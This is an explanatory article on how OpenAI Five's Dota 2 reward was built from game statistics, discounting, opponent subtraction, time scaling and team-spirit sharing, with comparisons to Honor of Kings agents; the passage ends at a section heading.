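# Reward design for long-horizon game agents: game statistics, discounting and the gap between score and winning

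## The game, the learning agent and the goal

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions, receiving a number called the reward, and shifting toward the actions that bring more of it. Reward design is the choice of how to set that number. In a short game, a designer can give one point for a win and let the program work out how to play. In a long game, the program makes thousands of decisions before the result, so a reward for the result alone gives it little to learn from. Designers therefore often add smaller rewards for things good players try to do, such as collecting gold or killing opponents. These shaped rewards speed up learning, but they also change what the program learns to maximise, and a team can lead in gold and kills and still lose.

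OpenAI trained OpenAI Five in 2018 and 2019 to play the video game Dota 2, and the system is unusually well documented. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) reports the weight of every rewarded event, the training schedule and a number of smaller experiments. The team's choices are hard to understand without some knowledge of the game.

### Dota 2

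Dota 2, released by Valve in 2013, is a game between two teams of five players on a square map. Before the match, each player picks one hero to control from a pool of more than a hundred, each with its own abilities. The teams have bases in opposite corners, and each base contains a large building called the ancient. The match ends when a team destroys the other's ancient or concedes. Nothing else counts toward the result, so a win counts the same even if the winning team has fewer kills and less gold.

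Three paths called lanes connect the bases. Every 30 seconds, each team sends a wave of creeps, small computer-controlled soldiers, down every lane, where they attack any enemies they meet. According to ONE Esports' beginner's guide, a team has to destroy the enemy's three towers in a lane in order, starting with the outermost, before it can damage the barracks behind them. Two more towers protect the ancient. A team that destroys enemy barracks gets stronger creeps in that lane, and a team that destroys all of them gets even stronger "mega creeps" in every lane.

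Heroes start weak. Experience raises a hero's level, which unlocks or improves abilities, and gold buys items that make the hero stronger. Both come largely from killing creeps, which players call farming. According to *Dote Night*, Rock Paper Shotgun's glossary for beginners, a hero gains experience by being nearby when an enemy creep dies, while the gold goes to whoever strikes the killing blow, known as the last hit. In a deny, a player finishes off a friendly creep that is about to die, so the opponents lose gold and experience they would have had. Killing an enemy hero also pays well, and a hero who helps without landing the final blow earns an assist. The dead hero sits out for a while and then returns at its base.

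Alphr defines a hero's net worth as the gold in hand plus the gold value of the hero's items, including those still with the courier, a small animal that carries purchases from the shop. Discussions of OpenAI Five's reward also refer to health, the damage a hero can still absorb; mana, the supply it spends on abilities; and Roshan, a powerful neutral monster. The team that kills Roshan gets the Aegis, an item that revives its holder once.

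All these numbers correlate loosely with winning. Team Liquid, a professional team, wrote in its guide for new spectators, *How to watch The International* (2017), that the team ahead in experience and gold often wins, but that one successful team fight can turn a match around. Defenders also have the high ground in front of their base, where attackers from below can miss and cannot see their targets. Some teams with a gold lead therefore never destroy the enemy ancient.

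A single player's statistics are even less informative. Some heroes, the carries, need a lot of gold to become effective, so their team-mates leave last hits to them. Team Liquid describe the job of their own "hard support" as buying the items that give the team vision and sacrificing his life to save the carries. His deaths and net worth look poor on the scoreboard even in matches he helped to win.

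### How an agent learns from reward

A reinforcement learning agent plays the game in a sequence of time steps. The state of the game at each step consists of every position, health value, item and timer. The agent receives an observation that covers only part of the state, because fog in Dota 2 hides any ground that no friendly unit can see. It then chooses an action, such as moving, attacking a particular unit or casting a spell. The agent's policy, usually written π, is the rule that turns observations into probabilities of actions.

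The policy in OpenAI Five was a neural network with about 159 million parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Five copies ran at once, one for each hero. At every step, each copy received about 16,000 values describing the game, instead of the pixels a human sees, and chose one of 8,000 to 80,000 available actions, depending on the hero.

After each action the agent receives a reward r, which may be zero or negative. Training aims at the return, the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

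G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much less a reward counts the later it arrives. The agent learns both a policy and a value function, which estimates the return the agent can expect from its current situation if it keeps following that policy.

The learning algorithm compares the value function's estimates with what happens in play. Suppose the estimate before a fight was 2.0, and the rewards that followed plus the estimate afterwards total 2.5. Play went 0.5 better than expected, and this difference is the advantage of the action taken. A policy-gradient method adjusts the network's parameters to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable, then collects new games and repeats. OpenAI used a policy-gradient method called Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which restrains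 how much the policy changes in one update.

The agent trained through self-play, with 80% of its matches against its current self and 20% against earlier versions. It played the earlier versions so that it would not forget how to handle strategies its current version no longer used. It began from random parameters. OpenAI (2018) reported that the heroes walked aimlessly around the map in the first games. After several hours of training they were farming and fighting over the middle lane, and after several days they were moving between lanes to gain an advantage.

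### One result for 20,000 decisions

When a team wins a match, some of its actions helped, some did harm and most made no difference. Identifying which actions had which effect is the credit assignment problem, and it gets harder as games get longer. Dota 2 runs at 30 frames a second and OpenAI Five acted on every fourth frame, so a 45-minute match of 81,000 frames had about 20,000 time steps of 0.133 seconds each. By comparison, Berner and colleagues put a game of chess at 80 moves and a game of Go at 150. Five heroes act at every step, so a Dota 2 team makes about 100,000 choices in a match that has one result.

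A team might blunder in a fight at minute 12, recover, and win at minute 45. If the agent is rewarded only for winning, with little discounting, the win reinforces the blunder as much as the recovery. This error averages out over enough matches because blunders are more common in losses than in wins, but the difference is so small that the agent has to play a very large number of matches to detect it.

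The training setup further separated actions from the match result. A single match could take up to two hours to run, and data that old was often useless or harmful by the time it reached the optimiser, because the policy had changed. OpenAI therefore sent the data in segments of 256 steps, about 34 seconds of play. A 45-minute match yields roughly 80 segments, and only the last contains the result. In every other segment, the value function's estimate at the end stands in for the rest of the match. The effect of a win therefore spreads backward through these estimates. The last segment improves the estimate for the situation just before it, which later improves the one before that, and so on toward the opening. A reward for a last hit arrives within moments of the blow, so it doesn't have to pass back through this chain of estimates.

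### OpenAI Five, 2018–2019

OpenAI trained OpenAI Five in a single run from 30 June 2018 to 22 April 2019. Berner and colleagues count 180 days of actual training in those ten months; the rest went to restarts and reverting changes that failed. The run used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, where one petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations per second for a day. OpenAI estimated that the August 2018 version had used 35. By the end of the run, the agent had accumulated about 45,000 years of play, according to OpenAI (2019).

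In August 2018, OpenAI Five lost both of its games against top players at The International, Dota 2's main tournament, after keeping a good chance of winning for the first 20 to 35 minutes of each (OpenAI, *The International 2018*, 2018). On 13 April 2019, it became the first AI system to beat the world champions of an esport when it defeated OG 2–0, in games of 38 and 21 minutes.

The matches used a reduced version of Dota 2. Both sides chose from 17 of the 117 heroes then in the full game, and OpenAI left out the items that let a player control several units at once. Hand-written rules, rather than the learned policy, controlled which items the agent's heroes bought, the order in which they improved their abilities, and where the courier went.

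From 18 to 21 April 2019, OpenAI let the public play against OpenAI Five. The system played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 7,215 of them, or 99.4%. Berner and colleagues note that these wins include 3,140 games that the human team abandoned, sometimes straight after choosing heroes. Without those games, OpenAI Five won 4,075 of 4,117, still about 99%. Only 29 teams accounted for its 42 losses, so some teams beat it more than once.

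Frequent changes during this run make it harder to learn about reward design from it. Valve kept changing the game, and OpenAI kept changing the network and the training settings. The team carried the old agent over each time with a set of techniques it called surgery, which it used more than twenty times. To check what the final set-up could do without this history, the team trained a second agent, called Rerun, from scratch. Rerun needed about 150 petaflop/s-days, a fifth of the original run's compute, and won over 98% of its games against the final OpenAI Five. Berner and colleagues date Rerun's training from 18 May to 12 June 2019, less than four weeks, but also say that it took two months. The longer figure looks right, because their schedule for Rerun includes a change on day 42. Rerun is the cleaner record of the two because it followed a simpler schedule, with changes to only four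 key settings.

### Measuring skill with TrueSkill

An agent playing a copy of itself wins half its games at any skill level, so its win rate in self-play doesn't measure progress. OpenAI instead used TrueSkill, a rating system that, like Elo in chess, infers skill from game results. It rated 83 reference agents by having them play one another, and set the scale so that an agent acting at random scored 0. During training, each version tested was rated after 750 games against reference agents of similar strength.

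A gap of about 8.3 points means that the stronger agent wins 80% of the time, and a gap of 10 points means about 85%. A hand-written script that could beat beginners but not amateurs was rated about 105, and the version that beat OG was rated 254. Four training runs with identical settings differed by about 2 points, so a difference of that size between experiments may be due to chance. The long curves make the later agents look somewhat stronger than they were, because all agents were tested on the newest version of the game and the older ones had trained on earlier versions.

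TrueSkill ratings depend only on wins and losses. An agent that learned to gather more gold without winning more often would earn more reward but keep the same rating.

### The goal and the reward

Berner and colleagues state their goal as a policy that maximises the probability of winning against professional players. They write that in practice they maximised a reward function that included additional signals, such as heroes dying and collecting resources. Winning was one of about twenty entries in that reward. OpenAI described the reward as mostly the statistics people track to judge how a game is going: "net worth, kills, deaths, assists, last hits, and the like".

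Written out, the two objectives are

- the goal: choose π to maximise P(win);
- the training objective: choose π to maximise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Maximizing expected return is the same as maximizing the probability of winning if the reward is 1 for a win and 0 for everything else, and γ equals 1. With a reward for gold, or with γ below 1, one policy may have a higher expected return while another wins more games. It is hard to tell from OpenAI Five's record how far this happened, because a system can beat the world champions and still play worse than it would have with a better reward. The team wrote the reward once, at the start of the project, based on their familiarity with the game, and made only minor changes afterwards. They found that it "worked fairly well" and that the extra signals were important for successful training, but did not claim to have found the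 best weights.

OpenAI Five's network had one output, the value function, that estimated the return from the shaped reward, and a separate output, trained on the results of games, that estimated the probability of winning. In the first game against OG, the estimated probability of winning reached 95% at about the eighteenth minute. This estimate had very little influence on the policy's training, but OpenAI used it to pick heroes before the match. A program computed the estimated chance of winning for all 4,900,896 possible pairings of two teams from the 17 heroes, and at each turn picked the hero that left the best chance against the opponents' strongest replies. The policy that then played those heroes was trained on the shaped reward, which counted gold, kills and towers as well as winning.

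## How game statistics become a reward

At every time step, OpenAI's training program measured how a hero's statistics had changed since the previous step, multiplied each change by a fixed weight and added the results. A hero that gained 100 gold and 50 experience while using a tenth of its mana had a sum of 100 × 0.006 + 50 × 0.002 − 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.625. The program then adjusted this sum for the opponents' rewards, the game time and the team-mates' rewards.

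The table below lists the weights Berner and colleagues report for the 2019 agent beside those OpenAI published in 2018. The last column divides the 2019 weights by 0.006, the reward for one unit of gold, to express them all in gold.

| Event | 2018 | 2019 | Goes to | 2019 weight in gold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold gained, per unit | 0.006 | 0.006 | hero | 1 |
| Experience gained, per unit | 0.002 | 0.002 | hero | 0.33 |
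| Gold spent without using the courier, per unit | none | 0.0006 | hero | 0.1 |
| Health, from zero to full | 2 | 2 | hero | 333 |
| Mana, from zero to full | 0.75 | 0.75 | hero | 125 |
| Dying | −1 | −1 | hero | −167 |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | −0.6 | hero | −100 |
| Last hit | +0.16 | −0.16 | hero | −27 |
| Deny | 0.2 | 0.15 | hero | 25 |
| Leaving the assigned lane (training only) | −0.02 | −0.15 per second | hero | −25 per second |
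| Courier's death | none | −2 | team | −333 |
| Gaining the Aegis | none | 5 | team | 833 |
| Outermost tower in a lane | 2.25 | 2.25 | team | 375 |
| Middle tower in a lane | 3 | 3 | team | 500 |
| Innermost tower in a lane | 4.5 | 4.5 | team | 750 |
| Tower beside the ancient | 2.25 | 2.25 | team | 375 |
| Shrine (a building that heals heroes) | 2.25 | 2.25 | team | 375 |
| Barracks | 6 | 6 | team | 1,000 |
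| Unlocking mega creeps | 4 | 4 | team | 667 |
| Ancient's health, from full to zero | 5 | 5 | team | 833 |
| Winning | 5 | 5 | team | 833 |

A "hero" reward goes only to the hero that took the action, while every hero on the team receives a "team" reward in full. An outermost tower therefore adds 2.25 for each hero, or 11.25 across the team. If heroes don't share their rewards, the tower is worth the same to each hero as 375 gold. If the five heroes share all their rewards equally, it is worth as much as 1,875 gold collected by one of them, because that hero's gold reward is split five ways. OpenAI increased the sharing during training, so the same weights increasingly favoured buildings.

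### Gold, experience and double counting

Most useful events in Dota 2 give gold, experience or both. Wharton's *Gaming Stats Part 2* lists creeps, enemy heroes, enemy towers, Roshan, pickups called bounty runes and the passage of time as sources of gold. A reward for gold and experience therefore already covers kills and last hits, and a further bonus for either would count the same event twice.

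OpenAI instead gave both events negative weights. Berner and colleagues explain that a kill brings so much reward through gold and experience that they used the −0.6 to reduce the total. For example, a kill that brings 300 gold, worth 1.8, and 300 experience, worth 0.6, earns 1.8 after the deduction instead of 2.4. A weight of −0.6 alone would teach a hero to let wounded enemies escape, but a kill still earns a positive reward whenever its gold and experience are worth more than 0.6. The deduction makes kills somewhat less attractive compared with towers.

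The numbers for a last hit are closer. According to the gaming site Blix.gg, a melee creep gives 35 gold and 57 experience, and a ranged creep gives 50 gold and 90 experience. With OpenAI's weights, the melee creep is worth 0.32 and the ranged creep 0.48. After the deduction of 0.16, they are worth 0.16 and 0.32. Berner and colleagues put the total for a last hit at about 0.4, so creeps may have given more in the version of the game they used.

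The deduction has a larger effect on the choice of whether to take the last hit at all. Nearby heroes gain the experience no matter who lands it, so taking the last hit adds only the gold reward minus the deduction. For the melee creep, that is 0.21 − 0.16 = 0.05, about the reward for eight gold. With the positive weight used in 2018, the same hit would have added 0.37.

Heroes kept the reward for gold when they spent or lost it. If spending had cancelled the reward, buying a 2,000-gold item would have taken 12 points from a hero, more than the 10 it could earn from destroying the ancient and winning. Hand-written rules chose the items, so each purchase would also have brought a large penalty unrelated to how well the hero was playing. The 2019 weights instead include a bonus of 0.0006 per unit of gold spent without the courier, or 1.2 points for a 2,000-gold item, presumably to encourage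 heroes to visit the shop themselves.

OpenAI's announcement listed net worth and assists among the statistics it rewarded, but neither version of the weights has an entry for them. The weights reward gold gained instead of net worth. Both measures rise when a hero earns gold, and neither falls when the hero buys an item, since net worth includes the item's value. When a hero loses gold or uses up an item, net worth falls but the reward already earned does not.

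Assists count toward the reward through the gold and experience that heroes receive for helping with a kill. Valve's *Product Update* patch notes give an older formula for dividing the gold among the allies involved. When two allies shared a kill, the poorer one's gold was multiplied by 1.3 and the richer one's by 0.7. The −0.6 applies only to the hero that lands the killing blow, so helpers receive their share without that deduction.

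Because OpenAI rewarded the agent for gold, the reward also depends on how Valve hands out gold in the game. The patch notes describe gold that only the losing team receives for a kill, so the same kill can be worth more reward to a team that is behind. When Valve changes the gold given for a kill or a creep, the agent's reward changes even if OpenAI keeps every weight the same. This may be partly why OpenAI made small adjustments to the reward when new versions of the game came out.

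A deny, in which a hero kills a creep on its own team, earns the hero no gold and mainly affects the opponents, so the reward gives it a separate positive weight. According to Dota 2 Wiki's *Experience points*, opponents get half the usual experience from a denied lane creep. Blix.gg gives a lower figure for melee creeps, 15 out of 57. An agent rewarded only for denies would spend the match killing its own creeps, which its team needs for attacking towers.

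### Health and mana

The reward for health follows a curve. If x is a hero's health as a fraction of its maximum, the value of that health is

h(x) = (x + 1 − (1 − x)⁴) / 2

The function h equals 0 for a dead hero and 1 for a hero at full health. When health changes from x to y, the hero receives a reward of 2 × (h(y) − h(x)), which is negative if it has lost health.

Take a hero that falls from 100% to 80% of its health:

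- h(1) = 1
- h(0.8) = (1.8 − 0.2⁴) / 2 = 0.8992
- reward = 2 × (0.8992 − 1) = −0.20

The same amount of damage from 30% to 10% costs three times as much:

- h(0.3) = (1.3 − 0.7⁴) / 2 = 0.5300
- h(0.1) = (1.1 − 0.9⁴) / 2 = 0.2220
- reward = 2 × (0.2220 − 0.5300) = −0.62

The two losses equal about 34 and 103 gold. They differ because the term (1 − x)⁴ hardly changes near full health but changes quickly near zero. A hero's last point of health is worth about five times as much as the first point it loses from full health.

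The curve affects which risks are worth taking. Suppose a hero must take damage equal to 20% of its maximum health to kill a ranged creep, which earns a reward of 0.32. At full health, the damage lowers the reward by 0.20, so the hero should attack. At 30% health, the same damage lowers it by 0.62, so the hero should stay back. With a straight-line reward of the same weight, the damage would lower the reward by 0.40 in both cases, and the hero would stay back both times. Human players are also more careful at low health, because one more spell may kill them.

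A hero that recovers its health regains the points it lost, so it can't increase its total reward by getting hurt and healing again. By the same formula, a hero that dies from full health loses 2 points for health and 1 for the death, then regains the 2 points when it returns to the game. The net loss is 1 point, apart from the effect of discounting and whatever the opponents gained from the kill. A support that dies so that its team can destroy an outermost tower can therefore end up with a net gain, since it receives 2.25 points for the tower.

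Berner and colleagues write that they set the health function once and never tuned it. The mana reward is linear, so a spell that uses a fifth of a hero's mana lowers the reward by 0.15, as much as 25 gold adds. If health were the only reward, heroes would stay at their base, and if mana were the only reward, they would never cast a spell. Losing health or using mana is therefore worthwhile only when it brings the agent more reward elsewhere.

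### Buildings, Roshan and the win

For towers, shrines and barracks, the team receives two-thirds of the reward gradually as the building loses health and the remaining third when it falls. For an outermost tower, the team receives 1.5 for the damage and 0.75 for the destruction. The agent can therefore learn from an attack that only damages a tower, but it still has a reason to destroy the tower because a third of the reward depends on it.

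Every hero receives the building reward, even if it took no part in the attack. In the first game against OG, two of OpenAI Five's heroes attacked a tower before the human players chased them away, and the team's creeps destroyed it half a minute later. In training, all five heroes would have received the reward. Towers also give gold, so this reward involves some double counting too, but here OpenAI made no deduction for it.

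The building weights rise along the route a team has to take to win, from 2.25 for the outermost tower to 6 for barracks. The three towers in one lane add up to 9.75 for each hero, nearly as much as the 10 points for destroying the ancient from full health and winning. An agent that learns to take towers has therefore learned much of what it needs to win before it ever wins a match.

The same weights can also reward delay. Before the correction for game time, a team that could already destroy the ancient would earn up to 19.5 more per hero by first taking all the towers in the other two lanes. The agent would have to weigh that gain against discounting and the risk of losing its advantage. The 5 points for the Aegis create a similar problem because the team collects them whether or not the item helps it win. If those points were the only reward, a team would keep returning to kill Roshan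 for the Aegis.

### What changed between 2018 and 2019

The building rewards in OpenAI's two published versions are equivalent, though they are defined differently. The 2018 version gave each standing building a score equal to its weight × (1 + 2 × its health fraction), and heroes gained or lost reward as that score changed. An outermost tower had a weight of 0.75, so its score fell from 2.25 at full health to 0.75 just before its destruction, and then to zero. The 2019 version gave the same total, also with two-thirds for damage and one-third for destruction.

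A win was worth 10 points in both the 2018 and 2019 versions. In 2018, the ancient had a weight of 2.5, which gave 5 points for its lost health and 2.5 for its destruction, and a win bonus added another 2.5. The 2019 version lists 5 points for the ancient's health and 5 for winning. The lane penalty may also have stayed the same, since the agent acted 7.5 times a second and a penalty of 0.02 per step would come to 0.15 per second.

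OpenAI added three entries. The bonus for the Aegis seems to reflect the system's expansion to more of the game, since OpenAI listed Roshan in June 2018 among the parts it had yet to include. The penalty for losing the courier may have a similar explanation, since OpenAI Five's matches up to 9 August 2018 used multiple couriers, while the 2019 version gave each side only one.

The changed sign on last hits is harder to explain. The notes to the 2018 weights describe the last-hit reward as a supplement to the gold and experience, whereas Berner and colleagues describe it as a reduction. A misprint seems less likely because the explanation changed along with the sign, but neither text gives a date or reason for a change. The creep values don't settle the matter. With Blix.gg's figures, a last hit on a melee creep is worth 0.16 with the 2019 sign and 0.48 with the 2018 sign, and the 2019 paper's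 total of about 0.4 lies between them.

### How OpenAI chose the weights

The team set the reward weights from its own knowledge of the game and kept most of them the same from 2018 to 2019. Berner and colleagues write that each experiment was too large and expensive for them to investigate every detail of the policy and training system, so they set many details, including some large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests.

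An agent can play well even when its reward contains a serious error. OpenAI reported in 2018 that the code behind the version that beat amateur players had a bug that gave a hero a large negative reward for reaching level 25, even though the reward for experience encouraged heroes to gain levels. A training run with this and other bugs fixed did better than the original, so the bugs had weakened the agent somewhat, though this wasn't apparent from its wins over amateurs.

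Some useful skills did not need their own reward. OpenAI had rewarded an earlier one-on-one agent for creep blocking, in which a hero walks in front of its own creeps to slow them down. A team member later left a two-on-two agent training while he was on holiday, and it learned to creep block without that reward. This was a chance observation, but it suggests that designers may include reward terms the agent does not need.

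### Similar rewards in Tencent's game

Researchers used much the same statistics in *Honor of Kings*, a Tencent phone game that some papers call *King of Glory*. Like Dota 2, it is a multiplayer online battle arena (MOBA) with creeps, towers and bases.

At Tencent's AI laboratory, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Parametrized Deep Q-Networks Learning*, trained a one-on-one agent with a reward built mainly from differences between the two sides. At each step it received

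- 0.5 × the change in the health difference between the heroes
- 0.5 × the change in kills minus deaths, counted as the agent's kills minus the opponent's
- 0.5 × the change in the difference in towers standing
- 0.001 × the change in the gold difference
- 1 × the change in the differences in tower health and base health
- 0.000005 × the hero's movement toward the enemy side of the map

and, at the end, 2 for a win or −2 for a loss. Xiong and colleagues explain what they wanted most of these terms to encourage. The gold term should make the hero collect gold, the health term should make it avoid attacks, and the tower terms should make it attack and defend towers. A hero that only avoids attacks would stay out of the fight, and the small reward for moving forward pushes against that.

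This reward treats kills in the opposite way from OpenAI's. A kill earns 0.5, equal to 500 gold, on top of the gold it pays. Destroying a tower counts three times, through gold, tower health and the number of towers standing. Xiong and colleagues set each weight roughly in inverse proportion to the usual size of its statistic, so that gold, which runs into the thousands, would not outweigh kills. They noted that their algorithm was not very sensitive to reasonable weight changes. They tested only a single hero against the game's built-in opponent, so the result may not hold for stronger play.

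*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent MOBA Game* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a program developed by researchers at the phone maker vivo, who had no access to the game's internal data. The program read the screens of phones running the game, so the rewards could depend only on what it detected there. Each hero received a personal reward for changes in its gold and health, plus a shared reward for destroyed towers and for the deaths of allies and enemies.

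Zhang and colleagues also tested their full system against a version trained without the shared reward. The full system won 66% of five-on-five games and 26 of 50 one-on-one games (52%), the latter being no clear advantage. The shared reward may matter more in a team because a hero's own gold and health reflect little of what happens elsewhere on the map.

Tencent later built an agent called Tencent Solo, which won 2,096 of 2,100 one-on-one matches against the public. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019) state in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI Five's reward inspired theirs. They wrote before OpenAI published its full paper and cited the 2018 announcement. Like OpenAI's 2018 version, their design gives a positive reward for last hits, but a larger one.

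OpenAI's influence is easier to see in *Honor of Kings Arena* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which introduced a public training environment for the game with a basic reward that users can change. Five of the reward's seven weights, those for gold, hero health, mana, deaths and kills, are identical to OpenAI's.

| Weight | OpenAI Five, 2019 | *King of Glory* agent, 2018 | Tencent Solo, 2019 | Honor of Kings Arena, 2022 |
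|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold, per unit | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Experience, per unit | 0.002 | none | 0.008 | 0.006 |
| Hero health | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| Mana | 0.75 | none | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Death | −1 | −0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Kill | −0.6 | +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 |
| Last hit | −0.16 | none | +0.5 | none |
| Tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | 1.5 | 10 | 10 |
| Win | 5 | 2 | none | none |

Wei and colleagues describe assists, last hits and winning as available rewards but list no weights for them. A designer who used the listed weights unchanged would reward gold, experience and tower damage, but would give no separate reward for winning.

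A weight copied into another game won't have the same effect, because the effect also depends on how much gold and experience players earn there. Ye and colleagues report that in games with the hero DiaoChan against a professional player, which lasted just under seven minutes on average, their agent earned 853 gold a minute to the professional's 431. By a rough calculation, that lead is worth about 23 points of reward over a whole game, and a similar lead in experience adds about 18. Taking a tower from full health to zero is worth 10, so most of the agent's advantage in reward came from gold and experience, even though the game ends only when a base is destroyed.

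## Corrections for opponents, game time and team-mates

The weighted sum of statistics measures what a hero and its team gained in one time step. OpenAI's training program then subtracted the opponents' gains from this sum, scaled the result by how long the game had lasted, and shared part of each hero's reward with its team-mates.

### Subtracting the opponents' reward

Only one team can win a game of Dota 2, but both can collect gold. If ρ (rho) stands for a hero's weighted sum, the program gave each hero i

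ρᵢ − mean(ρ of the five enemies)

OpenAI explained in 2018 that this prevents the agents from finding "positive-sum situations", in which both teams gain.

Suppose two teams stay in their own parts of the map and every hero collects 400 gold and 400 experience a minute. With the 2019 weights, each hero earns 400 × 0.006 + 400 × 0.002 = 3.2 a minute. Winning by destroying the ancient earns 10 once and ends the income from farming. Delaying the end of the game by a little over three minutes would therefore earn every hero on both teams as much as a win. In self-play the same policy controls both sides, so it could settle into farming without fighting.

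With the subtraction, each hero gets 3.2 − 3.2 = 0 while neither team attacks. If one team starts harassing the other, lowering its own income to 2.4 a minute and the opponents' to 1.6, its heroes each get 2.4 − 1.6 = 0.8 a minute and the opponents get −0.8. Without the subtraction, the same attack would have reduced the attackers' reward by 0.8 a minute because they farmed less, and the agent would have learned to avoid it.

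The subtraction also rewards defence. OpenAI's list of weights has no entry for losing a tower, but when the opponents destroy an outermost tower, each of them earns 2.25. Subtracting their average gives every hero on the defending team −2.25. Heroes that drive the attackers away avoid that loss.

This works less well for rewards that go to a single opponent, because the average divides them by five. When a hero denies a melee creep, one opponent misses out on 35 gold and 42 experience, by Blix.gg's creep values. After the deduction for last hits, that opponent's missed reward is about 0.13, which is worth only 0.03 to each hero on the denying team. The separate reward of 0.15 for a deny is five times as large.

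Each hero gets 5 for winning the match and −5 for losing it. The ten heroes' rewards add up to zero at every step, so the average reward in self-play is always zero and, like the self-play win rate, can't show whether the agent is improving.

Ye and colleagues at Tencent used the same correction to make the reward of their one-on-one *Honor of Kings* agents zero-sum. *Hokoff* (2024), a collection of recorded games for training agents without live play, gives the formula as a hero's reward minus the average reward of the enemy team.

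### Scaling by game time

Heroes become much stronger during a match. Berner and colleagues give the example of a hero that struggles to kill one weak creep early on and can later kill many with a single stroke. Late play therefore produces more reward in total, both positive and negative, and without a correction the agent would concentrate on learning the late game and neglect the opening. The program multiplied every reward except the one for winning or losing by

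0.6^(t/10)

where t is the number of minutes since the match began. The factor halves about every 13.6 minutes.

Suppose a hero collects 300 gold in one minute around the 5-minute mark and 900 gold in one minute around the 35-minute mark. Before scaling, the rewards are 1.8 and 5.4. Scaling multiplies these rewards by 0.77 and 0.17, so the early minute then earns more than the later one, about 1.4 against 0.9.

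The reward for gold falls as the match goes on, while the reward for winning stays at 5. The table shows this for a team whose heroes share all their rewards equally. If one hero earns 1,000 gold at the start, worth 6 points, each of the five heroes receives 1.2 points.

| Minute | Factor | Reward per hero for 1,000 gold | Gold worth as much as the win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.20 | 4,167 |
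| 10 | 0.6 | 0.72 | 6,944 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 11,574 |
| 30 | 0.216 | 0.26 | 19,290 |
| 40 | 0.130 | 0.16 | 32,150 |

Each hero receives a reward of 5 for a win and −5 for a loss, so one extra percentage point of winning probability is worth 0.1. Leaving discounting aside, the direct reward for 1,000 gold is worth as much as 12 extra percentage points at the start of the match and about 1.6 at minute 40. The reward therefore shifts during the match from depending mostly on game statistics to depending mostly on the result.

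All the other weights shrink along with gold. The penalty for a death falls from 1 point at the start to 0.13 at minute 40, although a late death can still lose the team the match and the 5 points for winning. The reward for destroying the ancient from full health falls from 5 to 0.65. At minute 40, each hero therefore receives 5.65 points for finishing the game instead of the unscaled 10.

OpenAI's 2018 formula applied the factor to all rewards, including the win. 1,000 shared gold was worth 1.2, compared with 10 for destroying the ancient and winning, and this ratio stayed the same throughout the match. If the 2018 description was complete, the weight shifted from statistics toward the result only once the win was later exempted from the factor.

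As a side effect, the factor makes the same gain worth more the sooner it comes. An outermost tower earns each hero 1.35 at minute 10 and 0.81 at minute 20. The factor therefore acts as a second discount, on top of γ, on every reward except the win. Berner and colleagues call the scaling a simple renormalisation and report no comparison with other rates.

### Team spirit

A hero that receives only its own reward has little reason to help a team-mate. A hero that receives the team's average has every reason to help, but it finds it harder to tell which of its own actions were good. OpenAI set the balance with a number it called team spirit, τ (tau), between 0 and 1:

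rᵢ = (1 − τ)ρᵢ + τ × mean(ρ of the hero's own team)

At τ = 0 each hero keeps its own reward, and at τ = 1 all five receive the same amount. Team spirit leaves the team's average unchanged, so applying it before or after subtracting the opponents' average gives the same result.

A kill at the start of a match might bring the killer 300 gold and 300 experience. After the deduction for kills, the killer's rewards sum to 1.8, and its team's average is 0.36. The victim loses 1 point for dying, so its team's average is −0.2. This leaves out the victim's lost health, which comes back when the hero returns. At τ = 0.5, the killer receives 0.5 × 1.8 + 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.2 = 1.28, where the 0.2 comes from subtracting the opponents' negative average.

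| | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killer | 2.00 | 1.28 | 0.56 |
| Each of the killer's team-mates | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Victim | −1.36 | −0.96 | −0.56 |
| Each of the victim's team-mates | −0.36 | −0.46 | −0.56 |

Team spirit also determines when a support should leave a last hit to a carry. At τ = 0.5, a hero receives 60% of the reward for its own gold and 10% of the reward for a team-mate's gold. Based on immediate reward alone, it should give up 100 gold only if a team-mate gains more than 600. This threshold falls to 225 at τ = 0.8 and 100 at τ = 1.

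A high τ makes the learning signal noisier. Berner and colleagues write that they ultimately cared about τ = 1, since the whole team's success matters, but that a lower value reduced the signal's variance early in training. A simplified calculation of the effect assumes that the five heroes' rewards vary independently and by the same amount. At τ = 1, the effect of a hero's action on its own reward then shrinks to a fifth, while four team-mates' rewards add variation that the action did not cause. The last column below shows how much data the agent would need to detect the action's effect.

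| τ | Share of own reward | Share of each team-mate's reward | Data needed, relative to τ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| 0.3 | 76% | 6% | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 60% | 10% | 1.11 |
| 0.8 | 36% | 16% | 1.8 |
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 5 |

In a real match heroes fight side by side, so their rewards are not independent and these figures are only a rough guide. They still suggest that moderate sharing does little harm and that most of the harm comes as τ approaches 1.

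OpenAI raised team spirit (τ) during training so that heroes would first learn to fight and farm individually. For the 2018 agent, τ went from 0.2 to 0.97, which OpenAI rounded to "from 0 to 1" in its announcement. In the final run, it went from 0.3 to 1.0. In Rerun, it started at 0.3, and on day 13 OpenAI began raising it to 0.8. OpenAI had planned to raise it further to 1.0, but Rerun reached OpenAI Five's skill level before then.

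The team also briefly drew τ at random from four values at the start of each game and told the agent which one applied, hoping it would explore both selfish and selfless styles of play. They decided this wasn't helping and went back to a fixed value. This left some unused parameters in the network that later turned out to affect its win rate.

### What OpenAI's experiment on team spirit found

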